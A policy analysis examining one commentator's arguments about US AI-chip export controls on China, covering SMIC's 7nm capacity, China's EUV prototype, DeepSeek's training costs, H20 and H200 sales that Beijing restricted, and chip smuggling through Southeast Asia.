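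Smith's claim that SMIC had delayed 5nm until at least 2026 was better supported. By July 2026, SMIC was making Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor with its third-generation process. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reported a teardown that still put the process in the 7nm class. It packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process, without using EUV machines, according to Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, but it is slower and less efficient than modern processes. Smith's description of Chinese chipmaking in 2025 as "stalled" is too strong, because SMIC kept improving its existing technology, although the next generation had not arrived.

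Production capacity was the tightest limit in 2026. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, considered it a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. James reported that SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter and raising prices. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, which Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, linked to demand for AI-related chips. Ma's examples are controllers and specialty memory, so the record revenue is weak evidence of how many AI processors SMIC produced.

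The older process also hurts Huawei's designs. The Hudson Institute reported in June 2026 that Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful in 2027.

China could ease the limit on its capacity without any EUV machines. SMIC prints its 7nm chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, an older technology, and in July 2026 Chinese companies began producing immersion DUV machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) described this as a move towards limited commercial use. The Institute for Progress's low forecast of Chinese output is conditional on strong allied controls on immersion DUV machines, among others. If the Chinese machines work reliably in large numbers, that forecast will be too low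 even if every ally keeps its controls.

### The EUV prototype and the "Potemkin breakthrough"

A working EUV machine would change much more. News came out on 17 December 2025 that scientists in Shenzhen had built a prototype. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) called it part of a secret project. The prototype, finished early that year, produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Smith stressed these limits the following January and doubted that China could obtain the mirrors it would need.

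Smith's scepticism has held up so far. No later public report seems to describe chips from the Shenzhen machine. In October 2026 a separate company, Langdao Silex of Shanghai, showed a prototype 15-watt EUV light source, one component of such a machine. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production. Experts told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that they doubted China could build a commercially viable machine within a decade.

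Smith's explanation for the publicity is weaker. He called the 7nm chip a "Potemkin breakthrough", a showpiece that Beijing announced to give American opponents of the controls an argument, and he suspected that the EUV prototype was another. He cited no document or witness for this motive but inferred it from the result, writing that the 7nm news "probably helped" those opponents persuade the Trump administration.

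Other writers offer more evidence of China's intent. Huawei released its phone while the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting Beijing. ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023) endorsed one China-watcher's description of this as an "orchestrated snub", and Defense One (2023) argued that the timing was meant to cast doubt on the controls. McGuire spoke of a significant Chinese propaganda campaign to convince the West that its measures were futile, and recalled that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said as much in public in 2024. Sullivan's statement is the best evidence of intent because he presumably saw relevant intelligence, though McGuire's account of it is second-hand.

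The EUV prototype fits badly with the theory that Beijing is campaigning to make the controls look useless, because Beijing did not announce it. A Reuters investigation revealed it, and Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) noted that the engineers had worked under fake names. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* recounts that another outside investigation, by the Canadian firm TechInsights, revealed the maker of the 7nm phone chip. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* finds that authoritative Chinese commentary openly admits the country's shortage of high-end compute, an admission that would work against such a campaign.

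Jo interviewed two South Korean professors about the Langdao Silex announcement. Ahn Jin-ho thought it might be meant to press Washington to lift its restrictions. Kim Hyung-joon pointed out that state-backed projects have to show results and attract funding, so some of the boasting may be aimed at people in China. American companies also have a reason to exaggerate China's progress. McGuire argued that once Washington began allowing sales to China of chips only slightly better than China's best, anyone who wanted to sell there gained by making Chinese chips sound better than they were.

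## What DeepSeek, the H200 sales and smuggling show

Much of the public argument over the AI-chip controls has been about a few episodes. The first began on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a general-purpose model it had released the month before. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store within a week, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day.

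Investors were reacting to the apparent cost. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which comes to about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That covers the final training run but not the earlier experiments or the price of the chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei compared V3 with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He thought the cost of reaching a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was roughly a year newer, and he estimated that its lower quality accounted for about another factor of two in cost, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and wants stricter controls, but CSIS agrees that the savings followed an existing trend, although it was a surprise that a Chinese company had made them.

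### Smith's lessons from DeepSeek

Smith's first lesson was that language models have little "moat", or protection from competitors. He argued that good mathematicians can learn the field from published papers, that most training data is on the public internet, and that a new team can find its own algorithmic tricks because so many are still undiscovered. He expected the business to end up like solar power, with heavy investment and thin profits.

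Smith described DeepSeek's parent as "a random hedge fund", which understates its resources. By mid-2022 the fund, High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, had that many. DeepSeek needed a lot of hardware, though not the backing of a national champion.

The second lesson was a response to Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as America's military advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner wanted AI labs to guard their algorithms and model weights as closely as the most secretive hedge funds guard theirs. Smith replied that this approach had already failed. Chinese researchers could invent algorithms about as good as the American ones, and distillation let them copy much of a model's ability without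 stealing anything from inside the lab. He also thought secrecy would backfire, because Chinese companies that shared their findings would reach superintelligence before American companies that kept theirs secret.

The first lesson has held up fairly well, since Chinese models were still less than a year behind in November 2026 despite China's shortage of compute. The second has a more mixed record. Chinese labs kept producing strong models, but American companies with proprietary models stayed ahead. The crackdown on distillation also appears to be putting pressure on Chinese labs, so guarding at least a model's answers seems worthwhile.

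Smith's third lesson was that the chip controls had not failed. To defend it, he had to answer the claim that the controls had made DeepSeek better.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Angela Zhang argued in the Financial Times that by limiting China's access to chips, Washington had "inadvertently spurred its innovation". John Villasenor made the same case in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 2025). He reasoned that engineers with plenty of compute feel little pressure to use it efficiently, whereas DeepSeek's engineers had no choice. He expected China to eventually make its own leading chips, and then to have both efficient algorithms and the hardware to run them.

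Smith relied on three replies. In one, *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, Heim and Huang argued that the controls had not had time to work, and that the real test would come when China had to upgrade the data centres it had filled before October 2023. They also expected the controls to hurt a whole industry more than any single training run. By their figures, AI companies use 60–80% of their compute for deployment, including serving users, so a country can train one excellent model and still be short of chips.

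The second reply, from Amodei, was that DeepSeek was not especially short of chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, made up of about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. Of the three models, only the H100 had never been legal to sell to China. Amodei guessed that the leading American labs had two or three times as many Hopper chips as DeepSeek.

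The H800 was one of the slowed-down chips that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. Officials had assumed that Nvidia would need years to design chips that met the 2022 limits. But Nvidia could turn an A100 into a permitted A800 by blowing fuses to slow its connections, and turning the H100 into the H800 took only minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, ten months before it acted.

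Smith's third reply came from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said that his problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips". Heim and Huang cite his estimate of a fourfold disadvantage in compute. Liang said Chinese labs needed twice the computing power to get the same results, then double that because they learned less from their data. His estimate measures a gap in efficiency, not how many chips the controls had kept from him, although a lab with less efficient methods does need more chips. Liang's view that chips were his main constraint is also difficult to reconcile with Amodei's reply that DeepSeek was hardly more constrained than its American rivals.

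Zhang and Villasenor have better evidence than Smith allowed. The analyst Ben Thompson noticed that many of DeepSeek's techniques are ideal for chips with slow connections, and the H800's connections were slow because of the 2022 rules. The controls therefore probably shaped DeepSeek's engineering. But DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies could use them on far more chips. Scarcity may have produced useful inventions without giving China an advantage. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds that the efficiency gains may have come from High-Flyer having plenty of chips early on, which let DeepSeek run more experiments.

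By late 2026 the time-lag argument looked sound. The US was well ahead in compute, and Chinese AI companies were complaining of a shortage. But chips kept reaching China through smuggling and foreign data centres, so this was not a clean test of the argument. Villasenor had warned about both routes in January 2025, and those warnings have held up better than his main argument.

Smith's belief that language models have no moat is in some tension with his wish to defend an American lead in them. He answers that hardware can be a barrier between countries even though it isn't one between American companies, which can all buy from Nvidia. This is consistent, but the lead in models has not grown along with the advantage in hardware. In January 2025, when DeepSeek had perhaps a third to a half as many chips as the top American labs, Amodei put its V3 model seven to ten months behind American models.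 Nearly two years later, the United States had about seven times as much compute as China, and China's models were about as far behind as before. Comparing a company with a country is crude, and a nine-month lag matters more when AI improves faster. Still, the growing American advantage in compute seems to have stopped China from catching up without pushing it further behind.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

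Jensen Huang argued for selling to China so that its AI companies would rely on American technology. According to Phenomenal World, his personal lobbying persuaded Trump to allow the H20, with the argument that a China dependent on American chips is better for the United States than one without them. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) describes this strategy of dominating the world's markets as one of two ways to keep a technological lead, the other being to build a wall around the technology.

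Smith thought the dependence argument was absurd. China's leaders had been working on their own chip supply for over a decade, he wrote, and would not stop just because Americans announced a plan to keep them dependent. Chinese companies would buy every Chinese chip they could get and "simply buy American chips on top of that". He also quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, who predicted in the Wall Street Journal that Beijing would limit imports from Nvidia if Huawei needed the customers.

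The H20 was the first test. In August 2025, a month after Washington promised Nvidia the licences, news organisations reported that the US government would take 15% of the revenue in return. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* counted orders from three Chinese companies for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, which would have more than doubled China's stock. But by September 2025 Beijing was reportedly telling its technology companies not to buy from Nvidia, so if either government backed off, it was China's rather than, as Smith thought, America's.

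H200 sales followed a similar pattern. Washington began considering licences case by case in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff. By May Beijing was reportedly blocking purchases. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

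Beijing then let some H200s through. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that Beijing required them to keep most of these outside the mainland. For most of the chips, that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* pointed out.

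On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 H200s. That estimate is consistent with reports that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, but not with another report that around 600,000 were in Hong Kong. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those as sales, or the reported figure was too high.

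Probably fewer than 100,000 H200s had therefore reached the mainland by December 2026. The Institute for Progress had estimated that a million would equal about four times the computing power China could produce in a year, so 100,000 would be about 40% of a year's production. That is useful to the companies that got them, but far from the "huge boost" Smith expected. If the 600,000 exist and Beijing lets them in, they would add more than two years' worth. Washington was not planning to stop them. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported in late November that Scott Bessent saw no need for further limits on older Nvidia chips.

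### What Beijing's refusal does to Smith's case

These events weaken the dependence argument, because Beijing turned down most of the chips that were supposed to create that dependence. Alperovitch's prediction was more accurate than Smith's. Smith was right about the government's priorities but wrong that Chinese companies would be free to buy American chips in addition to Chinese ones.

Beijing's response to the H200 also weakens an inference Smith drew from China's complaints about the controls. He argued that if the controls helped China build its own chip industry, Beijing would welcome them or at least complain less. Yet when Washington offered the H200, Beijing restricted it. Smith treated China as a single actor, but its AI companies want the best chips they can get, and Huawei wants customers. The controls can hurt the AI companies while helping Huawei, so Beijing can object to them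 and still use its own import limits to protect Huawei. Refusing the H200 may also have been easier while Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad, and Beijing had good reason to doubt a supplier whose government had reversed itself on the H20 within months.

Smith's Galapagos argument, that isolation could leave China with chips nobody else wants, has a similar problem. Beijing is now causing much of that isolation itself, so American policy alone will not decide whether China becomes isolated. Chinese state-backed media again called for self-reliance after Huang's troubles in November, according to *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

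So far, isolation has not kept Huawei small. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, an opinion piece, puts Huawei's AI-chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025 and an expected $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. This growth at home doesn't refute Smith, since he was worried about sales abroad. Amodei noted in January 2025 that there was no significant cluster of Huawei's AI chips outside China, but he took this as a sign that Huawei could not meet demand at home. As long as Huawei sells everything it makes to Chinese customers, nobody can tell whether foreigners would want its chips. A reader commenting under Smith's post suggested that Huawei is preparing to sell abroad by training engineers in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt. If so, China might end up with a rival system rather than an isolated one.

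### Megaspeed and the missing chips

Megaspeed is a data-centre company based in Singapore. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the US Justice Department was investigating whether the company had diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned from Nvidia that day, after revelations that included an affair with the head of a company under investigation for chip smuggling. She was also alleged to have ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after pressure from Trump.

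Hours later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Selling them goods covered by American export rules now requires a licence, which officials will refuse by default. At least four of the seven belong to Megaspeed or carry its name. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, did not claim that any had occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

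Even a smuggling conviction would establish only that one route to China existed. It would not show how many chips took other routes, or how many more China would have bought if sales had been legal, so it could not prove that the controls failed to keep out most of the chips. DeepSeek is also a poor test of the controls, because one strong model cannot show that they failed to slow an entire industry.

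Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate the scale at 1.5 gigawatts, enough to run 750,000 to a million chips if each draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Some of the evidence comes from customs records, in which China's server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's server exports to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server sent through Malaysia appears only in China's figure.

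Such a mismatch proves only that goods took an indirect route, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that China may legally buy. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices, and find that units shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, about what an AI server costs. They count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that is about 220,000 chips, or roughly a quarter of the total that 1.5 gigawatts implies. The rest of the estimate depends largely on private sources, and SemiAnalysis sells that data.

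Even 220,000 is more than twice the number of H200s that seem to have reached the mainland legally. Smith concentrated on the H200 decision, but illegal trade has probably supplied China with far more of Nvidia's computing power. In 2025 Amodei expected $10 billion of smuggling to be hard to hide. It did leave traces in public statistics, but the servers still got through.

### Weak enforcement or an unworkable policy

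Milton Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, argues that smuggling is predictable. He says controls on chips "cannot work without dragging ever-expanding parts of the digital economy" into them. He thinks the controls push Chinese companies towards local suppliers and so help Beijing achieve the self-sufficiency it wants. He compares them to America's attempt in the 1990s to restrict the export of cryptography, which it also treated as a weapon. America eventually gave up that attempt.

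The record since 2022 fits Mueller's description, because Washington has kept extending its rules, most recently to rented computing. But rules that need constant repair can still achieve something, as tax law does. The comparison with cryptography is weaker, because anyone can copy an encryption program, while only a few factories can make advanced AI chips. Mueller also emphasises that Beijing was already steering companies away from Nvidia and had started a $47 billion chip fund in 2024. But he can blame less of this on the controls if Beijing was determined to do it anyway.

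Others think Washington never applied the controls properly. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse it of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". Waldman (2026), in *Nvidia Case Is a Test for Congress*, quotes the Republican senator John Kennedy, who said the Commerce Department "appears" to have let China get around the controls, and stressed that word. Washington was slow to respond to the H800 and did not blacklist Megaspeed until after the scandal broke, which supports this view. However, CSIS cites reporting that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were legal. Closing that loophole helped create the black market, which is close to what Mueller would predict. The black market also shows that Chinese buyers did not consider the legal alternatives good enough.

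The November rule should help distinguish between the two explanations. If poor enforcement was the problem, shipments through Southeast Asia should fall and stay low. If Mueller is right, buyers will find another route, perhaps the data centres that Chinese companies may still build inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues relay early reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. It is too early to tell from a few weeks of disruption where the buyers will go next.

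After Huang's return, members of Congress pressed to go further with the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop legally exported chips from being redirected to China, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). Huang was due before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have to bargain.
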